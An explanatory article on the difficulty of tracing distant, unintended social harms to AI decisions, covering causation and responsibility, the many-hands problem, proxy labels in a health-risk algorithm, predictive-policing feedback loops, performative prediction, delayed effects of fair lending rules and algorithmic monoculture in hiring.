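# The causal connection problem in AI ethics: linking AI decisions to distant, unintended social harms

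## What it means to link an AI decision to a distant harm

The causal connection problem in AI ethics is the difficulty of linking an AI decision to a distant, unintended harm that it may have helped cause. For example, a system scores a patient, ranks a post or sets a rent, and people who never dealt with that system end up worse off, although nobody who built it wanted them to. "Causal connection problem" is a description of this difficulty, not an established term.

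Suppose a bank that wants only to reduce bad loans uses a model to predict which small businesses will repay. Shops in one neighbourhood get low scores, and the bank turns most of them down. The rejected shops put off repairs and let their stock run low. Over the next four years some close, customers drift to the next town, and the high street eventually fails.

Three questions are easily confused: whether the bank's decision was a cause of the failure, whether anyone can show that it was, and who is responsible. Answering one does not settle the others. The refusals may have ruined the street even though no evidence survives to prove it. Or an economist might prove that they did, and a court might still find nobody liable because the bank broke no rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out that in law, causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient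 for being responsible for it, since people often have to answer for harm that somebody else caused. Moral philosophers connect causation and responsibility more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share three conditions: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. On that view, the bank is not responsible unless its decision was a cause, and even then the other two conditions must be met.

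Intuition does not settle the question of cause either. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people judged an AI system's developer highly causal despite the developer's distance in the causal chain. This finding matters for how a jury or a newspaper might react, but it is not evidence that the developer's choice actually made the difference.

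### Decisions, rules and distance

"The bank's decision" can mean two things. A narrow decision is one output of an AI system on a limited task, such as one low score for one bakery. A decision rule is the model and settings that generate many narrow decisions, treated as a single choice by the developer or by the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). The difference matters because one refused loan probably did not close a high street, but a rule that refused nearly every shop on it might have.

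A distant harm is separated from the decision by time, scale or other people's actions, and all three apply to the high street. Four years pass, long enough for a recession or a new retail park to cause some of the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the designers of an automated decision system settle in advance how it will decide, and they rarely see the effects, which may reach people years later. Each score concerns one shop's credit, while the harm happens to a street, so an auditor could check every score, find each one defensible, and never discover the harm.

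The harm in the lending case also depended on other people's choices. Landlords kept rents up, shopkeepers chose when to close, and customers chose to drive elsewhere. In criminal-law theory, Baker's *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* describes a stricter version of this problem. It calls conduct a "remote harm" when it would be harmless except that it encourages someone else, acting independently, to commit a crime. Customers who shop in the next town commit no crime, so the lending case is only loosely related, but it raises the same doubt about how far causation extends through another person's free choice.

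### What would count as showing it

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Actual Causation*, a law casebook chapter, describes the test as "95% of the law of actual causation". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *causation in the law* also calls it the most widely used criterion, but notes the complaint that it identifies too many causes, too few, or both.

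For the high street, the test is whether the street would have survived if the bank had lent. Nobody can rerun the four years, so researchers try to approximate the world in which the bank made the loans. In a randomised experiment, they assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences to the condition. The bank could, for instance, lend to a random half of its borderline applicants. That would show how a loan affects a shop, but it would show much less about the street, because shops on one street depend on each other's customers. A proper test would have to randomise whole neighbourhoods. A natural experiment uses an outside event or a staggered rollout as a substitute for random assignment. If the bank introduced the model a year earlier in some towns than in others, for reasons unrelated to how their shops were doing, the late towns would show roughly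 how the early ones would have fared without it.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

All of this assumes that one can say what the harm is and who suffers it. The most useful account is *Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Smuha (2021). It adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and sorts harms by whose interest is set back.

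Her example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. When its use leads to discrimination against one such person, that is individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across all the people of colour whom the system processes, who may have nothing in common except skin colour. The system also causes societal harm, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system's bias damages that interest. Smuha gives another example from public administration, where the integrity of the justice system matters even to people who never go to court.

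The distinction between individual and societal harm matters for causation even if, as a sceptic could argue, an interest everybody shares is only the sum of many individual interests. Societal harm falls partly on people the system never scanned. A study comparing scanned people with unscanned people would miss it, because both groups live in the same less equal society.

"Distant" and "societal" are therefore different properties. The high street's failure is a distant harm, but most of that harm is collective in Smuha's sense, a sum of lost businesses, jobs and convenience. The harm becomes societal if the refusals also damage something the whole society has a stake in, such as equal access to credit.

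### Why the link is hard to establish

Smuha gives several reasons why harms of this sort go unnoticed and unproven. One is what she calls the knowledge gap problem. Developers and deployers say little about how their systems work or where they use them, so the people affected often do not know that they have been affected, and are even less able to prove what caused it. A refused shopkeeper knows about the refusal but may not know that a model produced it or that the neighbours got the same letter. A pensioner whose bakery has closed does not know that a model was involved.

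Smuha's threshold problem concerns people who know they have been harmed. The harm to each of them may be so small that nobody finds it worth challenging. Some will also have consented to the practice in return for a personal benefit, which she calls the egocentrism problem. Both problems affect whether anyone will find out that the decision caused the harm, not whether it did, since complaints and lawsuits are among the main ways a company's records become public.

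Societal harm from an AI system tends to appear over the longer term, which makes both the harm and its cause even harder to identify. It is also less tangible than an oil leak or a forest fire. The invented case is easier in this respect because anybody can count boarded-up shops. Damage to the rule of law is harder to measure, although Smuha thinks researchers can break it down into measurable elements, as existing rule-of-law indices do.

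Societal harm usually accumulates through widespread and repeated use of a system rather than coming from a single use, and it is difficult to make people feel responsible for a practice that does damage only in combination with what everyone else is doing. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) examines this problem for conversational assistants. Suppose a user grows more isolated over months of talking to one. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have led the user to the assistant, or both. The order in which they occurred does not settle which explanation is right. Averages can also mislead, because they can hide severe harm to a small group when most users are fine. This position paper presents these as mechanisms to investigate, not as harms it has found, and notes that repeated use can also support people.

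Recording harm one event at a time makes accumulated harm even harder to see. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested existing incident frameworks against the wave of non-consensual sexualised deepfakes that people made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, at a peak rate of roughly 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the pattern across millions of them reaches 4 or 5. A framework that assesses each incident separately has nowhere to record the higher rating. The people who made these images acted deliberately, but such a framework would miss the accumulation of unintended harms in the same way. This gap is avoidable, since European rules already require financial firms to group related computer incidents that share a root cause.

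### Many hands

The last obstacle on Smuha's list is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people and organisations each contribute a part. Dennis Thompson wrote about it in 1980 in connection with public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in articles of 1994 and 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) relates her observation in the 1996 article that the most visible and immediate cause of a mishap often lies somewhere other than where people made the decisions. She found the problem at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for every choice. Separate groups, some of them outside the company, write separate modules. Programs depend on other programs. Hardware can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from faults in the code.

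When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to establish who is responsible, even if the harm is severe and happens close to its cause. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients lying under it and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, overconfidence in the software and poor follow-up of accident reports. Any one of these might not have been fatal without the others, and the investigators Leveson and Turner concluded that it was hard to blame a single person.

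Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. Cooper and colleagues trace a model through several stages of work. People first turn a vague aim, such as deciding loans (one of the paper's examples), into a prediction task. Others then choose the data, the type of model and the training settings, pick a "best" version by some measure such as average accuracy, and monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow at a later stage. Many teams also start from a model that another company has already trained, which adds the many people who built that model.

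Smuha's own version has three levels, all of which apply to the lending case. At the level of the system, the fault might lie in the credit data, in the model or in how the two interact. At the level of the organisation, one department bought the model, another set the cut-off score, and branch staff sent the letters. At the level of the network of organisations, other banks may use the same model or a similar one, and the street may have failed because they all refused to lend. Smuha considers it "virtually impossible" to identify the problematic cause at this third level, and says there may not be a single one.

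Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, regarding the task of tracing harm back through reused models as a technical challenge that people can meet rather than a limit on what anyone can know. Their view conflicts less with Smuha's than it seems to, because they have a chain of components in mind and Smuha a whole sector. Good records would make it much easier to trace harm through a chain of components, but few such records exist at present. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains with few standards for record-keeping, in which every participant can plausibly point to another and people seeking redress go from one support channel to the next. Interviews with engineers, cited in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), suggest that this happens partly because people accept responsibility for the component they control and may ignore harm elsewhere in the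 chain.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

The harm was unintended because nobody at the bank meant to close a high street, but the bank may still have known it could happen. If an analyst warned in a memo that the street would suffer, the harm was foreseen. If nobody thought of it, it was unforeseen. It was unforeseeable only if nobody in the bank's position could reasonably have anticipated harm of that kind. People who say "we never imagined this" are claiming that the harm was unforeseen, though they often want listeners to believe it was unforeseeable.

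Unintended harm need not involve a malfunction either. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* distinguishes systems that fail to do what their designers intended from systems that do it with unwanted side-effects, and asks whether a comparable system could do the same job without those side-effects. The lending model may predict repayment very well, but if another model would have predicted it as well without harming the street, the bank should explain why it didn't use that model.

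What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, which spread much faster than he expected. Because worms were new at the time, one commentator questioned whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse today.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) holds that developers and deployers of systems built for one task either know the possible harms or could foresee them. This is convincing for wrongful refusals and discrimination, but less obviously so for a high street that failed partly because of choices by landlords and customers. Still, a bank knows how much small shops depend on credit, and a kind of harm can be foreseeable even when the exact route to it is not. The street's failure was therefore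 probably foreseeable, even though it was unforeseen. Effects much further in the future are stronger candidates for unforeseeable harm. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) argues that the effects of deliberate attempts to improve the long-term future are hard to predict for systematic reasons.

### Where the literature discusses it

Work on this problem uses several terms with different meanings. "Traceability", the Council of Europe's word for the difficulty of detecting a harm, finding its cause and assigning blame, comes closest to covering the whole problem. "Many hands" and "responsibility gap" (a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility) concern who should answer for a harm.

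Other terms, such as Smuha's "societal harm" and "structural", "large-scale" and "systemic" risk, describe the kind of harm. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers, found using search terms that included the last three. The sources of risk it identifies in them include cumulative effects and unclear attribution of responsibility. In finance, "systemic risk" usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through linked failures, whereas the EU's AI Act uses it for large-scale effects of the most capable general-purpose models, including "reasonably foreseeable" effects. A bank's lending model could therefore ruin many local shopping streets without posing a systemic risk in the Act's sense.

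"Accumulative risk" covers harm that builds up over many uses or decisions, even if no single one is clearly harmful. Some writers apply the term to very large harms. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), whose title names a related idea, quotes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI-induced damage to economic and political structures could slowly accumulate until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse.

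## How a narrow target and its feedback harm people outside the task

A system can perform its narrow task well and still harm people. This often happens through a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimises in place of what its designers care about. Designers use proxies because databases rarely contain what they care about. A hospital records bills and diagnoses rather than health, and a social media company ranks posts by engagement because it cannot measure whether they benefited the reader. Harm arises where the proxy differs from the real aim. It can also arise through a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour that shape its later outputs.

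### Cost in place of illness

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to select patients for them. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool with data from a large academic hospital.

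The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all enrolled between 2013 and 2015. The data included each patient's risk score, the insurance claims from which the software calculated it, and records of later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of risk forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

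The software used one year's claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. It did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other barriers, including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

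A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and so the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast would have reproduced the gap in spending.

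The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many patients the hospital passed over. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the cut-off were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap relied on how many conditions patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows in advance, so these figures are not the effect of fixing the algorithm, though people often quote them that way.

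A second experiment gives a better idea of what a different algorithm could have done. The researchers trained new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest, changing only the label, which is the quantity a model learns to predict. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label reduced predictive power only slightly. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model, but the group under the chronic-conditions model accounted for more of the illness.

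This experiment comes close to a but-for test of the decision rule. With the same patients, inputs and training method, a different label nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the list. The experiment did not measure how much healthier the extra patients would have been. The researchers relied on the general view that care management programmes work, but their own checks ruled out a large effect on patients' test results within the same year. The evidence that patients missed out on help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their health suffered as a result.

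Doctors had a say in which patients entered the programme after they were scored, so they could in principle have corrected the problem, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

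### Why researchers could prove it

Companies usually keep such software secret, so outside researchers can often document a disparity but must guess at its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the predicted label and the later outcomes, and they needed all of them. They would have concluded that the software was fair if they had seen only scores and costs, and they could have found the gap in illness but not explained it if they had seen only scores and diagnoses.

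The manufacturer, which had the most reason to dispute the finding, confirmed it by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That reduction comes from a test on the manufacturer's data, not from a change in who received care. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers were still working on a better version that they hoped to include in a future release.

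### Patrols and the records they produce

Arrest counts are a proxy for crime, but they also depend on where police patrol, because officers can only come across crimes in the places they are sent. If software uses those discoveries to decide where to send officers next, it learns partly from its own earlier choices.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

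Suppose crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the officer happens to go to A first, finds a crime and adds a red ball, the chance of going back to A rises to two in three. Another discovery there raises it to three in four. The share of red balls eventually settles, but from this start it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If the urn instead starts with six red balls and four black ones because police used to patrol A more heavily, A will receive 60% of patrols on average in the long run, although it has no more crime than B.

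The result is more extreme when crime rates differ. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get about 52% of them. When half the balls in the urn are black, 1,000 visits are split evenly, adding 50 red balls for A and 55 black ones for B, so about 52% of the new balls are black. Once the urn is 60% black, 1,000 visits add 40 red balls and 66 black ones, so 62% of the new balls are black. When the urn is 90% black, 91% of the new balls are black. The share of black balls is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with every patrol.

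That proof describes the limit, which may be very far away, so a police department cannot use it to judge whether it has a problem this year. Ignoring chance, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour and has these crime rates would become 60% black after about 7,000 new balls, or more than 180 years at one patrol a day. The loop runs faster if the areas differ more, if officers find more crime each day, or if the software discards old records.

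Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), whose work Ensign and colleagues built on, simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. PredPol is a commercial program that assumes each crime raises the chance of more crimes nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Lum and Isaac gave it the city's historical crime records and separately estimated actual drug use from public health surveys. When they added the simulated patrols' discoveries to the data, the predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

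Ensign and colleagues then ran their urn model on the same data. The Oakland area with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use was much more even, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 61% of officers to the first area, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending all of them there. In 300 year-long simulations of PredPol itself, the allocations varied widely from run to run and did not settle on the right share.

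Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where officers patrol. In the urn model, if reports and discoveries count equally and the crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B, A receives 46.4% of patrols in the long run instead of the correct 47.6%, an error that hardly matters. If crime is twice as common in B as in A, A receives 27% when it should receive 33%. The loop therefore does the least damage when the areas have similar crime rates, which is also when police have the least use for a prediction. These figures assume that residents report crime at its true rate whatever the police do, which Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt.

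They also propose filtering the software's input instead of changing the software. If police spend 90% of their time in area A and 10% in area B, the department would discard 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The two areas then contribute equally to the input if crime is equally common in both. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right shares.

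The urn results are proofs about a model, and the Oakland results are simulations that start from real records. Neither measures what happened in a city that used the software, or how extra patrols affected residents. The loop could be much weaker in a department where commanders often ignore the predictions, or where most records come from residents' calls. The simulations are good evidence that a department should filter its data, but much weaker evidence that a particular neighbourhood was over-policed because of a program.

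### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, patrols change the records while the amount of crime stays the same. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general framework for such cases.

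They write θ for the parameters of a model, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that appears once that model is in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution. Here each model produces its own, so its real error is the average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. The usual response to changing data is to retrain, which means finding the best model for the data the last model produced, deploying it, and repeating the process. A model is at a stable point if retraining returns it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it produces.

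An example adapted from theirs about biased coins shows how this affects borrowers. Suppose half of all applicants are risky and half are safe, and that if the bank charged everyone the same interest rate, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones would default. (These default rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.) The bank instead sets interest by predicted risk. Every 10 percentage points that a prediction is above 50% raises the actual default rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lowers it by 2.

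A model trained on the old data predicts that 70% of risky applicants will default. The bank charges them more, and 74% default. After retraining, the model predicts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further retraining, both the predictions and the default rates settle at 75% for risky applicants and, by the same steps, 25% for safe ones. An auditor would then find that the predictions match outcomes exactly, although 5 in every 100 risky applicants default because of how the bank used the model. The overall default rate would not reveal the harm either, because the rate for safe applicants falls by as much as the rate for risky ones rises.

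Another model can have a lower error than the stable one. In this example, a bank that minimised average squared error would predict an 83% default rate for risky applicants, of whom about 77% would then default. Its predictions would be less accurate for each group, but the total error would fall because outcomes would be more lopsided and so easier to predict. Low prediction error is therefore weak evidence that a model is good for the people it scores.

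Whether repeated retraining converges depends on three quantities. ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. β is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or roughly how sharply the loss rises away from the single best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to it. In the lending example, each step is a fifth of the one before. This guarantee therefore requires people's behaviour to respond only mildly to changes in the model.

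When people respond strongly to a model's predictions, retraining the model may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app recommends a country road as the fastest route, and so many drivers take it that it becomes congested. If the app then recommended the main road to everyone, the congestion would move back there. Perdomo and colleagues describe a toy case with the same structure, in which the model alternates forever between two wrong predictions.

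Feedback can be beneficial and intended. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe US school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate and then give those students extra help. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong, as the districts intended.

Two features of the framework limit its use for analysing distant harm. First, it assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. Shops that closed under a bank's old lending model do not reopen when the bank retrains, so a failing high street does not fit that assumption. The survey covers later versions that allow for history. Second, *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework has no case in which nobody deploys a model. It can therefore be used to compare one model's effects with another's, but not to define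 the effect of using a model at all, which a but-for test often requires.

These results are mathematical. In the accompanying credit experiment, Perdomo and colleagues used real applicants' data but assumed how applicants would respond to the model. Researchers would have to measure ε, how strongly people respond in practice, separately in each setting.

### How a fairness rule can lower later scores

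Even a rule that a bank adopts to protect a disadvantaged group can harm that group through later effects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show how with a model of lending in which borrowers who repay gain credit score points and borrowers who default lose them. The average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in the borrower's score after a loan.

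Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two in three. Take a disadvantaged group of 100 people, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. If the bank lends only where it expects a profit, it might lend to just the first 20, which would raise the group's average score by 10.5 points.

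Now suppose the bank must lend to this group at the same rate as to a better-off group. If that rate is 40%, the next 20 people also get loans, and the average gain increases to 12 points. At 60%, the bank has to lend to people who are as likely to default as to repay, and the gain falls to 4.5 points. At 80%, the average score drops by 3 points. Liu and colleagues call a result worse than the profit-seeking bank's "relative harm" and a decline in the average score "active harm". A bank might lend at such a rate if the better-off group were much larger, because turning away profitable customers from that group to equalise the rates would cost more than making some bad loans.

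Liu and colleagues studied equal lending rates across groups and a second rule that equalizes rates only among those who would repay. They found that either rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the numbers, so the model does not show that fairness rules backfire in general. In some settings, equal lending rates across groups cause a decline and the second rule does not. The rules do harm in fewer cases when the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, and such underestimation is often the reason for adopting them.

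The basic model may make lending look worse than it is because of the assumption that people who are refused a loan see no change in score on average. Refusal can do more damage than a loan to a shopkeeper who needs credit to keep the shelves full. Liu and colleagues explain how to add the harm of refusal to the model. If that harm is large enough, some loans that appear harmful in the basic model would be better for the borrower than no loan.

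The experiments in *Delayed Impact* with US credit scores from 2003 agreed with its theory, but they also relied on assumed rules for how scores change. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that *Delayed Impact* assumes the link between a decision and its later effect is known. The 2022 paper's own method needs only records of what followed an existing model's predictions. A bank could hardly supply such records for effects on a whole neighbourhood, because few banks track what happens to the customers of a shop that was refused a loan.

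Designers also cannot rely on intuition to foresee these harms. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* that people cannot hold in their heads a causal structure with feedback loops and time delays. They recommend that designers map that structure with the people the system will affect. This might have prompted somebody to ask what a default does to a borrower from Liu's bank, though it would not have given the bank the right lending rate.

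Delayed effects can also make a fairer rule better for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, even though it looked more expensive on the data available beforehand. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) find such cases in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, which adapts the same lending model. For rules that never lower any group's acceptance rate, this happens when borrowers at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender after a loan than after a refusal. The result is again a proof, with calculations on credit score data.

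They add a warning that recalls the bank with the 83% predictions. If the lender judges its model by accuracy rather than profit, the model's results can improve because borrowers have become worse off. After a bad loan has pushed people far down the scale, it is easy to refuse them correctly the next time they apply.

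## When many firms use the same algorithm

A shopkeeper who is refused a loan by one bank can normally try another. That helps much less if the other banks use the same model, or models that make the same mistakes. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the failure of one widely used model from the simultaneous failure of several models, which can happen when developers train them on similar data. Using five vendors instead of one protects against the first kind of failure but not necessarily the second.

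### A better tool that leaves every firm worse off

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that firms can hire weaker applicants when they all use the same ranking algorithm, even if it ranks applicants more accurately than their managers do. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can use its own managers' ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The second firm to hire takes the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

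Suppose three people apply, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's managers rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, the excellent applicant is equally likely to come second or last, and the order of the other two is random.

If both firms rely on managers, the first firm hires the excellent applicant 60% of the time. When it fails, the second firm hires that applicant 70% of the time. Its managers rank the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, and in another 10% of cases their first choice has already been hired and the excellent applicant is next. One of the two firms therefore hires the excellent applicant 88% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the first hires the excellent applicant 70% of the time. When it fails, the second firm has the same faulty list, which ranks the excellent applicant second only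 half the time, so one of the two firms hires the excellent applicant 85% of the time.

Yet neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm. With managers at both firms, each has a 44% chance of hiring the excellent applicant. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 50.5% and its rival's falls to 40.5%. Once both have switched, each has a 42.5% chance, and a firm that went back to managers would drop to 40.5%. In this example, each firm gains by switching but both end up worse off if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 76%. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough to make up for the lost second opinion.

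The general theorem is that if two conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the person at the top of either list must be better on average than the person second on that list. Second, the firm hiring second must do better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. In another standard description, the Plackett–Luce model, the first condition fails and sharing a ranking does no harm.

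The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected benefit is about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. In another case, the total falls by about 4%. They can also construct cases in which the loss is severe. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is better evidence that firms could overlook a loss than that the loss is large. It also counts only employers' gains, so it doesn't show how applicants fare.

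### The same people rejected everywhere

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. This pattern, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, is called outcome homogenisation.

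A company's error rate does not show whether the people it wrongly rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten great candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two people get no offers. If no one is rejected more than once, all ten get at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

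Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the difference with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom every decision-maker fails) ÷ (product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates)

The denominator is the share expected if the failures were independent. For the three companies, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all reject the same two candidates, the observed share is 20% and H is 25. If no candidate is rejected by all three, H is zero. An H of 1 means that universal failure is as common as expected by chance.

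Toups and colleagues applied the same comparison to commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%. In each of the eleven datasets, all the systems failed on the same input more often than they would have by chance.

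This doesn't prove that shared technology was the cause, because three unrelated systems could all fail on a muffled recording. The researchers chose not to adjust for difficulty because what is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person. They also found that when diagnosing skin disease from photographs, dermatologists had even more uniform results than the models did.

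Experiments by Bommasani and colleagues in 2022 come closer to isolating a cause. They trained sets of models either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Training on the same records generally made it more common for every model to fail the same person, although the models' error rates were almost identical, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In the image tests, models built on a shared foundation model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch.

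### Four million job applications

The best evidence from actual hiring concerns pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through online games. For each position, it builds a model that compares an applicant's play with that of the employer's existing staff to determine whether to recommend the applicant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models did not recommend 41.8% of the applications. The paper counts these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at applications that were not recommended.

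Ten percent of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. To estimate the rate expected by chance, the researchers calculated how often every application would fail if each had come from a different, randomly chosen person. The observed rate was higher for every number of applications. By contrast, when Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms in an earlier experiment, the results closely matched the rate expected by chance.

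That contrast suggests that relying on a single vendor makes repeated rejection more common, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The earlier experiment covered only entry-level jobs, and its invented applicants differed from firm to firm, so the researchers had to decide which applications to count as the same person's. The repeated rejections could also come more from the shared test than from the similarity of the models. An applicant's game results stay on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect every application in that period.

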